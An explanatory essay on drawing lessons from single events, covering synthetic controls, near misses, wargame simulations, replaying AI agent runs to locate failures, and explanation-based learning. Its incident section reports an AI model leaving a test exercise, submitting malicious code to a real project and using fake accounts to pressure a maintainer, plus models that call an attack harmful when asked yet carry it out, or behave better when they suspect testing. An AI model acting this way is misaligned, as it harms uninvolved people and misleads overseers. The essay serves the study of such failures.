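Building a synthetic control takes judgment, as a historian's choice of comparison does. A formula picks the weights, which makes the method look more objective, but a researcher still has to decide which characteristics the formula should match. Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2020), in *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, tested seven common ways of choosing which earlier outcomes to match, such as all of them, every other one or only their average. In simulated data with 12 periods before an event that had no effect, each version alone gave a false alarm 5% of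 the time. A researcher who tried all seven would have had at least one false alarm to report 14% of the time. Dropping the two versions that match only an average or only three dates cut this to 11%.

They also reran the German study in 14 versions, using each of the seven with and without the other economic characteristics. Nine gave the lowest possible p-value of 0.059, three gave 0.118, and the other two gave 0.353 and 0.588. They advise matching on every earlier outcome unless there is a strong reason to balance other characteristics, in which case they advise reporting many versions and combining them into one test. The combined test for Germany again gave 0.059. The long-run effect was negative in all the versions they trust, though its size varied.

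Researchers also choose the donor pool. Francis (2025), in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, objects that Abadie and colleagues left out countries that did badly in the 1990s, which could exaggerate the German loss. In their 2011 draft, Abadie and colleagues defended leaving out Finland and Sweden, which had financial crises, and Ireland, which had a boom, because all three got zero weight when included. Leaving them out therefore did not change the synthetic West Germany, but it could still have affected the placebo test, where Finland's slump might have produced a ratio comparable to West Germany's.

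Francis also found that the income figures were in each year's own dollars, not in 2002 dollars as the article stated. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2025) accepted this in *Erratum*. They divided all the series by one American price index, got nearly identical results and noted that the percentage effects stay the same. West Germany kept the largest ratio, although the ratios became much smaller. A common index can't settle Francis's further objection, because it doesn't change countries' incomes relative to each other. When Francis used series that hold prices constant at a reference year, trying each year from 1960 to 2003, only 8 of the 44 versions had a p-value below 0.10. Abadie and colleagues reply that no harmonised series of that kind exists for West Germany and the donors. The direction of the long-run effect looks fairly secure, but its statistical significance does not.

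Readers of such studies can check some of this themselves. *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026), a scheme for grading studies, covers whether the blend fitted well before the event, whether the researchers trimmed the donor pool and whether the result holds under a different choice of characteristics. Software errors are harder to spot. In *A Response to Green and Aronow (2026)*, Xu (2026) acknowledged that a package for a later variant of the method had skipped a step until December 2025 and could therefore drastically understate the uncertainty.

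Businesses use a related method for one-off campaigns. *Inferring Causal Impact Using Bayesian Structural Time-Series Models* (Brodersen et al., 2015) describes how to estimate the effect of an advertising campaign on, for example, clicks on a company's website. The method fits a model to the clicks before the campaign, using their trend, their seasonal pattern and their relation to other series that the campaign should not affect, such as searches for general industry terms. The model then forecasts the clicks without the campaign, and the difference between the actual and forecast clicks is the estimated effect. The forecast includes a range of uncertainty that widens over time, so the company can see when the forecast has become too uncertain to be of much use. The weak point is again the comparison series. An advertisement that makes people curious about the whole industry also raises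 the searches, so the model underestimates the campaign's effect.

### Escapes as warnings or as proof of safety

A single convoy has no thirty-year record to match, but the agency may have had other trips that almost went wrong. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) pointed out in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* that when two aircraft nearly collide, the airline learns both how close it came to disaster and that its crews can avoid one.

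An organisation that studies a near miss in place of an accident has to assume that the two would have had the same causes up to the point where chance made the outcomes differ. That is reasonable if a landslide hits the road ten minutes after a convoy passes, but less reasonable if the organisation uses a long list of flat tyres to study landslides, which have different causes.

Suppose the agency's surveyor thinks it equally likely that landslides come down close to a convoy on 2% of trips or on 20%, and that one such slide in ten hits the trucks. The chance that a slide hits the next convoy is then 1.1%. Now a slide comes down just behind the trucks. This is ten times as likely on the more dangerous road, so the chance that the road is the more dangerous kind rises from 50% to 91%, and the chance that the next convoy is hit rises to 1.8%. A clerk who recorded only a safe arrival from the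 same trip, leaving out the landslide, would lower the estimate slightly, to 1.09%.

An escape can be good news if a defence worked. If the agency had built a barrier above the road and thought it equally likely to stop 99% of slides or only half, seeing it stop one would raise the chance that it was the 99% kind from 50% to 66%. So the director should ask what prevented the harm and whether it will be there next time.

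People often judge a decision by its outcome without asking what else could have happened. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions led to success, to failure, or to a problem that only luck kept from becoming a failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who failed. The outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in judgements of physicians therefore also benefits managers who avoid failure only by luck.

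In another experiment, participants chose whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or wait. They all saw the same failure data, but only some got an extra paragraph of near-miss information (*Electronic Companion*, 2008). Those who did were more willing to drive. This might be partly sensible, since a run of escapes is a reason to doubt an estimated failure rate. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but attribute the riskier choices mainly to the storm feeling less dangerous, not to a new calculation of the odds.

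Insulating foam had struck the space shuttle on many flights without disaster, and NASA managers came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a foam strike damaged Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the wording matters. People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur take more risks afterward, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace-safety professionals, says the research is "unequivocal" that people usually find near misses reassuring. The 2012 result suggests that this tendency is strong but changeable. Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room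 for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports that Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines learn from close calls, though not as fully as they could. Airlines have unusually strict rules for reporting close calls, so a relief agency would probably learn less from its own.

### Getting more out of one event, or none

March and colleagues considered organisations with too little history to learn from, such as an army that rarely fights or a firm facing a kind of accident it has never had. They described how such an organisation can experience its few events more richly or simulate events it has not had.

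One way to experience an event more richly is to look at more of it. The late convoy produced one arrival time, but it also produced a loading time, a fuel bill, a dozen radio calls and a decision that the dispatcher made in ten minutes at seven in the morning. The agency can learn from how the dispatcher decided even before the trucks arrive. It can also ask drivers, dispatchers and the people waiting for food how they interpret the delay. They will notice different things, and their disagreements can show the director which explanations to test. The agency may also discover from the delay what it wants, for example that it minds a late convoy less than one that nobody can reach by radio.

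This approach assumes that more detail about one event can replace more events. Detail can help establish what happened, but a hundred observations of one snowy trip give little information about how often it snows. Considering more interpretations also creates a conflict, which March and colleagues stress, between getting people to agree on what happened and getting it right. An agency that settles quickly on one account can act together, but possibly on a mistake, and if it keeps six accounts open it may never act.

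Their other remedy is to treat what happened as one draw from the many things that could have happened, and to construct some of the others. This can be more accurate than relying on the real event alone, because a single event is a very noisy guide to what usually happens. Suppose convoys over the pass are on time 60% of the time. An estimate from one trip is either 0% or 100%, and its typical error is √(0.6 × 0.4), or 49 percentage points. A simulation that always gives 45% is off by 15 points, and it would take about eleven real trips to do as well. But in practice nobody knows how far off the simulation is, and running it a thousand times doesn't reveal the error, because that only gives a more precise estimate of 45%.

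Simulations can show how a battle might have gone under different conditions. On 26 February 1991, during the Gulf War, American armoured troops destroyed a much larger Iraqi force at a place in the desert they named 73 Easting, and lost almost nobody. Researchers interviewed the crews, surveyed the ground and rebuilt the battle in a computer. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle used simulations of it to test two explanations for the lopsided result. One was American technology, such as thermal sights that could see through blowing sand, and the other was Iraqi mistakes, such as poorly prepared positions and a failure to post proper warning. Removing either the American technical advantages or the Iraqi mistakes sharply increased American losses in the simulation. Biddle concluded that the two had worked together and that neither alone explained the result.

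Reading about the battle could not separate the two causes, because they occurred together in the only battle there was. The simulation could separate them by changing one and leaving everything else the same. But its answer holds for the real battle only if the model's rules for movement, detection and gunfire are right, and stay right under the changed conditions. Reproducing the historical result is a necessary but weak test of those rules. A model that overstates both the range of the American guns and the skill of the Iraqi crews might produce the right casualties because the two errors cancel, and would then go wrong when someone changed the sights. It would be better evidence if a model fitted to one battle correctly predicted another.

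Wargames with human commanders can include surprise, confusion and bad judgement, which are hard to program. In 1974, officers at the British military academy at Sandhurst played out the German invasion of Britain that Hitler had called off in 1940, with veterans of both sides among the umpires. The Germans got ashore, but the Royal Navy cut their supply lines and the landing failed. Such a game is useful for finding problems that a planner has overlooked, such as how to keep an army supplied across the Channel. It is weak evidence of how likely the invasion was to fail, because it is a single episode whose result depends partly on luck and the umpires' rulings. The players also knew how the war had ended. Players refighting a real battle may even know where the enemy was hiding, and a move chosen with that knowledge does not show that the original commander should have made it.

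## Replaying an AI agent's run to find what went wrong

Engineers can return an AI agent to an earlier point in its run with no record of what happened afterwards, whereas the officers at Sandhurst could not forget how the war had ended. Before each step, the language model reads a text containing the task, its earlier actions and their results, and then writes its next action. Everything else it depends on is in the files and programs it is working with, including any notes it has saved. If engineers supply the same text and restore the files and programs to their earlier state, the agent is in the same position as before.

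The restored agent may still act differently, because models usually choose their words partly at random. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) points out that models on a company's shared servers can vary even with that randomness turned off. This variation is useful because thirty runs from the restored point show roughly how often the agent succeeds from there, though one run shows very little.

### Going back to one step

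To *replay* an agent's run, engineers record its *trajectory*, which lists every action and result. They restore the state at a chosen step, change one thing or nothing, let the agent continue many times, and compare how often it succeeds.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replayed runs of agents that fix software bugs. They started a fresh copy of the agent's computing environment and reran the recorded commands in order. After each command they compared the result and the changed files with the record, ignoring details such as timestamps. If anything else differed, they discarded the run. Otherwise they gave the agent only its recorded messages up to the chosen step and let it continue with the steps it had left. They then used the task's own software tests to judge whether each continuation had succeeded.

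According to Shah, engineers can change a step by making the agent take a different action, altering a tool's output, editing the earlier history, or switching to another model. They can also let the same agent decide again without changing anything, which shows how far the result was already settled at that point.

Because of randomness, we still can't say what this particular run would have done after a different choice. But the success rate comes from many replays from the same moment, so it is much more relevant to this run than an average over several hundred different convoys would be to any one of them.

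### The chance of success from each step

Shen and colleagues call the chance of success from a given step its *prefix value*. If h_t is the history up to step t, then

V(h_t) = probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from h_t with its remaining steps

The prefix value starts at the agent's ordinary success rate on the task and falls to zero by the end of a failed run. The drop at step t is V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t). The drops add up to the starting value, so dividing a step's drop by that value gives the step's share of the total loss.

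In this invented example, an AI agent fails to fix a bug in the relief agency's convoy timetable, and engineers rerun it 40 times from each of several points in the failed run.

| Point in the run | What the agent had just done | Successes in 40 continuations | Prefix value | Share of the loss since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | 24 | 0.60 | |
| Step 10 | Listed the program's files | 24 | 0.60 | 0% |
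| Step 11 | Opened the time-zone file and took it for the source of the bug | 8 | 0.20 | 67% |
| Step 25 | Rewrote the time-zone file | 6 | 0.15 | 8% |
| Step 40 | Ran the tests, which failed | 0 | 0 | 25% |

The agent lost two thirds of its chance of success when it opened the wrong file, though someone reading the record would probably blame the rewrite or the failed tests. Shen and colleagues call a failure like this a *cliff*, because one step accounts for at least half of the loss. When the loss is spread more thinly over many steps, they call it *erosion*.

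Engineers who look only at success rates can easily blame too early a step. Here, an agent that decides again from step 3 succeeds 60% of the time, but this doesn't show that step 3 was the mistake, because the agent also gets a new chance at step 11. To avoid this problem, Shah looks for the latest step at which deciding again still rescues the run more often than chance would explain. In the table, that step comes after step 25, since the agent still recovers from there 15% of the time. Shah's rule therefore finds when it became too late to rescue the run, rather than where the agent lost most of its chance of success, which is where the success rate drops most.

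It may also take two mistakes together to cause a failure. Correcting either one is then enough to prevent it, so each looks fully responsible. Shah divides the blame by averaging each step's contribution over the combinations of steps that could be held fixed. In an artificial case where the failure needed two mistakes, the two steps received scores of 0.44 and 0.45. Shah tested the method only on artificial cases, where the right answer was known in advance.

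Showing that a run is beyond saving takes many continuations. Shen and colleagues looked for a *point of no return*, after which they could be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 15%. After eight failures in a row, the upper limit on that chance is still about 25%. After 24, it falls to about 10%.

### What judges find by reading the record

Reading the record of a run, or having a language model read it, is another way to find the mistake, and it takes less computation than replaying the run. Researchers call this *failure attribution* when the aim is to name the step or agent that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark task, along with the Who&When dataset of 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

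"Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?" defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Nobody tested this by correcting the mistakes and rerunning the tasks. Instead, three experts spent about 84 hours in total reading the logs. They were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their first answers and settled the doubtful cases by discussion. The best automated method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time.

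Models have since become much better at this. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report that the best of five recent commercial models named the expected step in 52% of the shorter logs, which average nine steps. On the longer logs, which average 29 steps, the best score was 39%. They also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models, which usually found the step far more often than the models' own answers did. But all of these scores measure agreement with people who had also only read the logs.

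Shen and colleagues tested such readings against prefix values. They ran an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, eight times on each of 150 bug-fixing tasks. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. They studied 47 failed runs, all from the 21 tasks that the model solved between two and six times, because a run's failure is weak evidence about that particular run if the agent always fails the task. They continued these runs 15,576 times, or about 331 times per run.

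Four OpenAI models then judged each run, naming the first mistake or answering that there was none. Shen and colleagues mixed in ten successful runs without telling the judges. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human with a software background also read 30 of the failed runs and the same ten successful ones.

| Who read the record | Found no mistake in a failed run | Flagged a mistake in a successful run | Steps blamed where success did not drop | Named the decisive step |
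|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 46 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 46 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 47 | 4 of 10 | 21 of 36 | 1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 13 of 47 | 3 of 10 | 26 of 34 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 12 | 1 |
| Human | 7 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 |

The four judges together blamed 162 steps, but the chance of success did not drop at 107 of them (66%). Only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step. The human rarely flagged a successful run, but found the decisive step in only 2 of 30 runs. Of the steps the human blamed and Shen and colleagues checked, half showed no drop in the chance of success.

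These figures need some discounting. The judges had to name the first mistake, and an agent can make a real mistake without hurting its chance of success, so a judge who flags a successful run may have read it correctly. The prefix values are also noisy. With 16 continuations on each side of a step, a true drop from 40% to 30% would show up as no drop about a third of the time. In simulations, the full procedure found the exact decisive step only 28% of the time, so even a perfect judge would often have disagreed with it. This noise could account for some of the 66%, but probably not most of it. Besides, 43 of the 162 labels fell after the point of no return, when the run already had almost no chance of succeeding.

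The decisive step is hard to see because it usually looks ordinary. In 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first change to the code, and in 81% of all the runs the agent was only reading something at that step. In one run, the agent's chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to zero when it searched for the wrong part of a program at step 6. Judges tended to mark the later point at which the agent stated its wrong diagnosis in full or acted on it, much as a hospital team reviewing an error stops at the nurse who skipped a check. In addition, 30 of the 47 failures were erosion, where the chance of success declined gradually, so judges asked for a single mistake had to pick one point in that decline.

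A more practical test is whether restarting the agent at the blamed step helps. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting where their curves favoured it would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the step a judge blamed would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points, because the judges picked steps too late in the failed runs and also interrupted runs that were going to succeed. The calculation generously assumes that the curve-based policy never interrupts a successful run. They also actually restarted the agent in 30 of the failed cases, and it succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% when it carried on.

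A weaker agent gave much the same results over 60 failed runs, though it came from the same family of models. Both agents worked on the same set of software tasks, so the 66% may not hold on others.

### Whether a repair worked or the agent got lucky

People often rerun an agent after it fails, and when the second run succeeds they tend to credit whatever changed between the two. Suppose the timetable agent succeeds on 40% of its attempts and has just failed. An engineer reruns it three times, each time with a different sentence added to its instructions. Even if all three sentences are useless, the chance that at least one will seem to work is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

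Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how often an agent's failure recurs when nobody has fixed anything. They gave 200 web tasks to three systems of cooperating agents, which produced 536 failures in 600 runs. Rerunning the task reproduced the original failure 67.97% of the time. In the remaining cases, the failure disappeared or turned into a different one. Replaying the recorded run up to the step that annotators had marked as faulty, and continuing live from there, reproduced the original failure 80.78% of the time.

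Successes were no more stable than failures. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 original successes failed at least once. An agent that stored a lesson from one of those successes would often have been learning from a lucky result.

They then compared ways of repairing the 536 failures. Three methods reran the whole task up to three times. One gave no guidance, one asked the agents to reflect on their failed answer, and one added a critic. The other three went back to a single step, and did so only once.

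| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Full rerun with a critic's advice | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Full rerun after reflection | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Full rerun without guidance | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Return to the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Return to a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Return to a suspicious step, with an instruction about what looked wrong | 1 | 20.15% |

The feedback did no better than simple repetition. The targeted method used a third as many attempts as the best full rerun and repaired almost three times as many failures, so extra chances are unlikely to explain its advantage. It is less clear how much of the advantage came from choosing the step and how much from the advice, because the method did both at once. Letting the agents decide again at the suspicious step without advice would have separated the two.

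An agent can give a correct answer on a rerun even though the original fault remains. In one task, the agent had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. It did not obtain the weather records in the original run or in any rerun. With two of the methods, it reported that it could not answer. In the unguided rerun, it answered 30%, which the benchmark accepted as correct, but said it was relying on general historical patterns.

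So the credit due to a repair is its gain over letting the agent try again from the same point. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, define it as

gain = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

If the timetable agent succeeds 50% of the time after a repair at step 25, and 15% of the time from the same point with its original rewrite, the repair raises its success rate by 35 percentage points. Liao and Liang also found that the gain depends on which agent carries out the remaining steps. They had a small model attempt household tasks in a simulated home and proposed several repairs for each failure. When a model twice as large tested the repairs, its picks raised the small model's success rate by 25 points less than the repairs the small model picked from its own trial runs. Twenty trials per repair by the larger model were no more useful for choosing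 repairs than two by the small one.

The larger model often succeeds without help, so its trials can't show which repair a weaker agent needs. A newer version of the same agent can be a poor guide for the same reason. After one more round of training, the new version made choices that lowered its predecessor's score by 55 to 60 points. A company that replaces the model behind its agent therefore can't assume that earlier repairs will still help.

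### How faithful the copy is

Replay depends on restoring the right state, and engineers can get that wrong without noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed program in place of a language model, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment. Five copies restored from the same saved state agreed with each other in all 24 cases. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

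The environment used a long sequence of random numbers to generate tool failures, but the saved state did not include the original run's position in that sequence. Every copy therefore started from the same wrong position, and the copies matched each other exactly. Comparing them only with each other would not have revealed the error. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position too, all the copies matched the original.

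In this test the error did little damage, because the fixed program retried failed tools and the final grades never differed. The error also matters less for prefix values, which average over fresh randomness, than for a claim about what one particular run would have done. It is still unknown whether such errors change how real models behave. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who attributes an agent's failure to something in its history to continue the run with that thing changed, and to report how closely an unchanged replay matches the original. Few researchers do anything like this. In a survey that used two language models to code 41 papers on agent failures, at most three papers restored a working state partway through a run and continued the same agent.

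Engineers can also create a situation that could never have occurred if they edit the agent's history without changing its files to match. If the timetable agent deleted a file at step 20, and they remove the deletion from its history but leave the file missing, the restored agent has no record of why the file is gone. To learn the full effect of the deletion, they have to go back to a point before it, or correct both the history and the files.

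Shen and colleagues could rebuild 70 of the 94 runs they tried, because the others printed values that changed each time, so their findings apply only to runs that can be reproduced. The step limit also complicates replay, since an agent that resumes at step 60 of 100 has 40 steps left. When Shen and colleagues repeated the first ten cases with a full allowance of steps, the decisive step stayed within three steps of its original position in six of them. What looks like a mistake late in a run may therefore be partly due to a shortage of steps.

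The outside world is harder still to restore. In one replay by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia refused a request it had answered in the original run. If an agent has emailed a hotel, engineers can restore the agent's files, but the clerk has read the message and may have given the room away. Shah excludes tools with real side effects for this reason. Investigators of real deployments have to simulate the people and systems the agent dealt with, and the agent may notice that they are simulated.

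### An incident with real people in it

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, faced this problem after an incident in July 2026. It was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 in an exercise with internet access. The model left the exercise, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs.

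In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise, so its behaviour may have been an honest mistake that better information would have prevented. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run. They had the run summarised up to the moment before the model submitted the code, as is routine when a run's text grows too long for the model. They then added statements to the summary suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model continued from there for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating replies from the outside world.

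The additions did not reduce the attacks. With 16 of them in the summary, the model continued the attack in every replay. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays. Yet about four additions were enough for the model to answer more than half the time, when asked directly, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. This makes it hard to blame the attack on missing information. It also shows that asking an agent about its failure can mislead investigators, since the model's answers were a poor guide to its conduct. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm.

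The investigators also looked at how the model had concluded that the maintainer was simulated. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. But human programmers who use such assistants also keep these files, so the file was not evidence either way. All the reasons that the investigators judged clearly invalid favoured a simulated maintainer. If the errors had been random, some would have favoured a real one, so the pattern suggests that the model was reasoning towards a conclusion that would let it continue.

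Replays also changed the account of some earlier incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real systems during other tests because the models mistook those systems for part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after replaying the runs from various points with edited evidence and examining the models in other ways. Extra hints that the systems were real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, and it attacked much less often when the edits suggested that the attack was unauthorised. The same remedy would therefore not have suited both models.

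A third model in those incidents had stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, which looked like good judgement. But when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the run, it kept attacking in most of the replays. The model had looked better than it was because of how one run ended, like the manager of the NASA mission that escaped failure by luck.

The main weakness of these replays is that the model may suspect a test. The outside world in them was simulated, so the suspicion is correct, and a model that attacks an invented maintainer might not attack a real one. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results. Suspicion can also make a model look better. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, but the investigators think this may be partly because it more often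 noticed that its conduct might be under test.

They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model writes that it knows it is in one. The July incident supports this, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing when real people were involved. The rule is a sensible way to decide how far to trust a model, since dismissing a true warning is dangerous, but it explains less about what caused the July attack. The replays show that more evidence of a real victim did not stop the model when the victim was invented, and nobody can responsibly repeat the experiment with a real one.

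## Turning one case into a general lesson

Replays of the 2026 incidents showed that two models that had both attacked real systems needed different remedies. We can correctly explain why one agent failed, or why one convoy was late, without knowing which other agents or convoys the explanation applies to. The relief agency's director, for example, still has to work out whether snow would stop the same trucks if they had chains on or were on a gentler slope.

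The record of one late convoy cannot show which features caused the delay, because they were all present at once. If it lists 20 yes-or-no features, such as snow, a full load and a Tuesday departure, any combination of them might be the condition for a delay, which leaves 2²⁰, or about a million, possibilities. Narrowing these down takes information from outside the episode. A second late convoy that shared only eight of the features would leave 2⁸, or 256, provided that both delays had the same cause. Knowledge of how snow stops trucks could narrow them further, and it would rule out the Tuesday departure even without a second delay.

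### Explaining one cup

In the 1980s, computer scientists built programs that generalised from a single example by first explaining it. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, set out a common method for them. The program starts with a definition of what it must recognise, one example, a set of general rules called the *domain theory*, and a restriction on the terms allowed in the rule it produces. It uses the theory to prove that the example fits the definition, then keeps only the features the proof needed.

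Their best-known example is a cup. The program defines a cup by its function, as an open vessel that stands stably and that someone can lift. A vision system can't recognise a cup from that definition, so the finished rule must describe only physical structure.

| What the program knows about the object | How the proof uses it | In the finished rule? |
|---|---|---|
| It is light and has a handle | Light things with handles can be lifted | Yes |
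| It has a flat bottom | Things with flat bottoms are stable | Yes |
| It has a hollow that points upward | Such things are open vessels | Yes |
| It has a certain colour | Not at all | No |
| Edgar owns it | Not at all | No |

The program infers that anything light with a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing hollow is a cup. A program that relied on resemblance alone would need examples of cups with other colours and owners before it could ignore colour and owner.

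The theory can also supply limits far beyond the values in the example. In another illustration, a box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 stands safely on an end table. In the theory, weight is volume times density, an end table weighs 5 by default, and it is safe to put a lighter object on a heavier one. The program concludes that any object whose volume times density is below 5 can go on an end table. The box weighed only 0.1, so the limit of 5 came entirely from the theory.

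Mitchell and colleagues accept that such a program learns nothing that its theory did not already imply, but the example shows which implications are worth working out. The theory of cups implies a vast number of designs that no one has made, and a program that started from the theory alone could waste computation on them.

The rule is therefore only as reliable as the theory. Someone whose end table weighs 2 could follow the stacking rule and put a box weighing 4 on it, which the theory's principle forbids. The mistake is in the assumed weight of the table, so studying the box more carefully would not reveal it.

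The same thing can happen to the agency. Its first draft of a lesson was "after snow, send heavy convoys by the valley", on the theory that heavy trucks climb badly in snow. On packed snow, though, the grip of the tyres and the pull of gravity both grow in proportion to weight, so the total weight cancels out. Roughly,

steepest slope a truck can climb = grip × share of its weight on the driven wheels − rolling resistance

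With a grip of 0.2, a rolling resistance of 0.02 and two thirds of the weight on the driven wheels, a loaded truck can climb a slope of about 11%. If unloading leaves only half of the weight on those wheels, the limit falls to 8%. The loaded convoy got stuck on a 12% slope, which seemed to confirm the director's theory. On another pass with a 10% slope, the lesson would keep off the loaded trucks, which would get up, and allow the empty ones, which would not. (Deep, loose snow is more complicated, because heavier trucks sink further into it.)

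In *Explanation-Based Learning*, DeJong and Mooney objected to six features of the framework, including how it treated learning by observation and how it organized knowledge into larger patterns, or *schemata*. A program from their group at the University of Illinois learned from a short story in which a man kidnaps a millionaire's daughter and exchanges her for money. It worked out why each step helped the kidnapper and stored a general plan for kidnapping that left out the victim's blue jeans. It could do this because it already had rules about what people want and what they will pay to protect.

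Most people who draw lessons have a much weaker theory than these programs had. No theory of economics can prove why one company's shares doubled in a year. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that even a weak theory can narrow the search, by suggesting that the company's cash reserves may matter and that its president's middle initial probably does not. An earlier program, ANALOGY, had no general rules, only annotated examples. It inferred that a cup's flat bottom makes it stable because a flat bottom had made a brick stable, and then applied this to everything with a flat bottom. A tall, narrow vase is a counterexample that the program had no way to predict.

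A second example can correct this kind of rule. Smadar Kedar-Cabelli proposed explaining each example and then merging the explanations. If a ceramic mug is graspable because of its handle and a styrofoam cup because of its conical shape, the merged rule can require either a handle or a conical shape. Or it can require only that the object be graspable, which covers more cups but is harder to check with a camera.

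### What people carry over from a story

People rarely write out their theories, so psychologists have studied generalisation by telling people a story and watching whether they apply it to a different problem. The standard test is Karl Duncker's puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour. Only strong rays can destroy the tumour, but rays that strong would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong enough to destroy tissue only where they meet.

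In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would blow up a large force but let small groups through, so the general sends small groups down many roads to arrive together. The students then had to work out how to destroy a tumor with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. When the instructions said the story might help, 76% of 47 students thought of aiming weak rays at the tumor from several directions, compared with 8% of 50 students who had read no story.

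In another experiment, students memorised the fortress story along with two unrelated ones, and then tried to solve the ray problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it, compared with 3 of the 15 who were not told. Perhaps only one of those 3 had noticed the connection. The two groups remembered the story equally well, so most of the students who were not told knew the story but did not recognise that its lesson applied.

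Students also carried over bad ideas from stories. In a third experiment, they had to work out how the general could take the fortress. Some suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, and 42% of these then suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with 14% of the others. This does not help, because the healthy tissue still receives as much radiation as the tumour. Knowing one solution that worked can also make people stop looking for others. After reading the fortress story, only 2% of students suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28% of those who had read no story.

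Reading a second story improves the results, but only under certain conditions. The second story was usually about a fire chief who puts out a blaze by having a ring of people throw water on it all at once. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, found that students who read two such stories and described how they were alike did better than students who read one. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, varied the comparison, the delay and the setting.

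| What people had read | Gap before the ray problem | People | Solved it without a hint | Solved it in all, counting a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One relevant story and one unrelated story | None | 20 | 25% | 30% |
| Two relevant stories, not compared | None | 19 | 16% | 74% |
| Two relevant stories, compared | None | 19 | 47% | 68% |
| Two relevant stories, compared | 30 minutes on another task | 35 | 11% | 71% |
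| Two relevant stories, compared | One week | 15 | 7% | 47% |
| Three relevant stories, compared with detailed questions | One week | 23 | 74% | 91% |

Comparing the stories nearly tripled the share of people who used them unprompted, but the gain disappeared after half an hour on an unrelated task. Catrambone and Holyoak think the change of setting was the main obstacle, because a week's delay lowered the share only a little more. Without guidance on what to compare, people often wrote about the plot, such as the hero who saved the day. When asked how the goals, obstacles and methods of the two stories were alike, only 26% named a key part of the solution. More detailed questions, such as why the soldiers had to arrive at the same time, raised this to 86%.

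The 74% in the last row is impressive, but it comes from 23 people, and the experiment made several changes together. It added a third story, asked more detailed questions and reworded the ray problem to mention rays arriving all at once. The experimenters also knew the answer, so they could write questions that led people to it. Nobody can do this for the director, because nobody knows in advance what the late convoy has in common with the next one.

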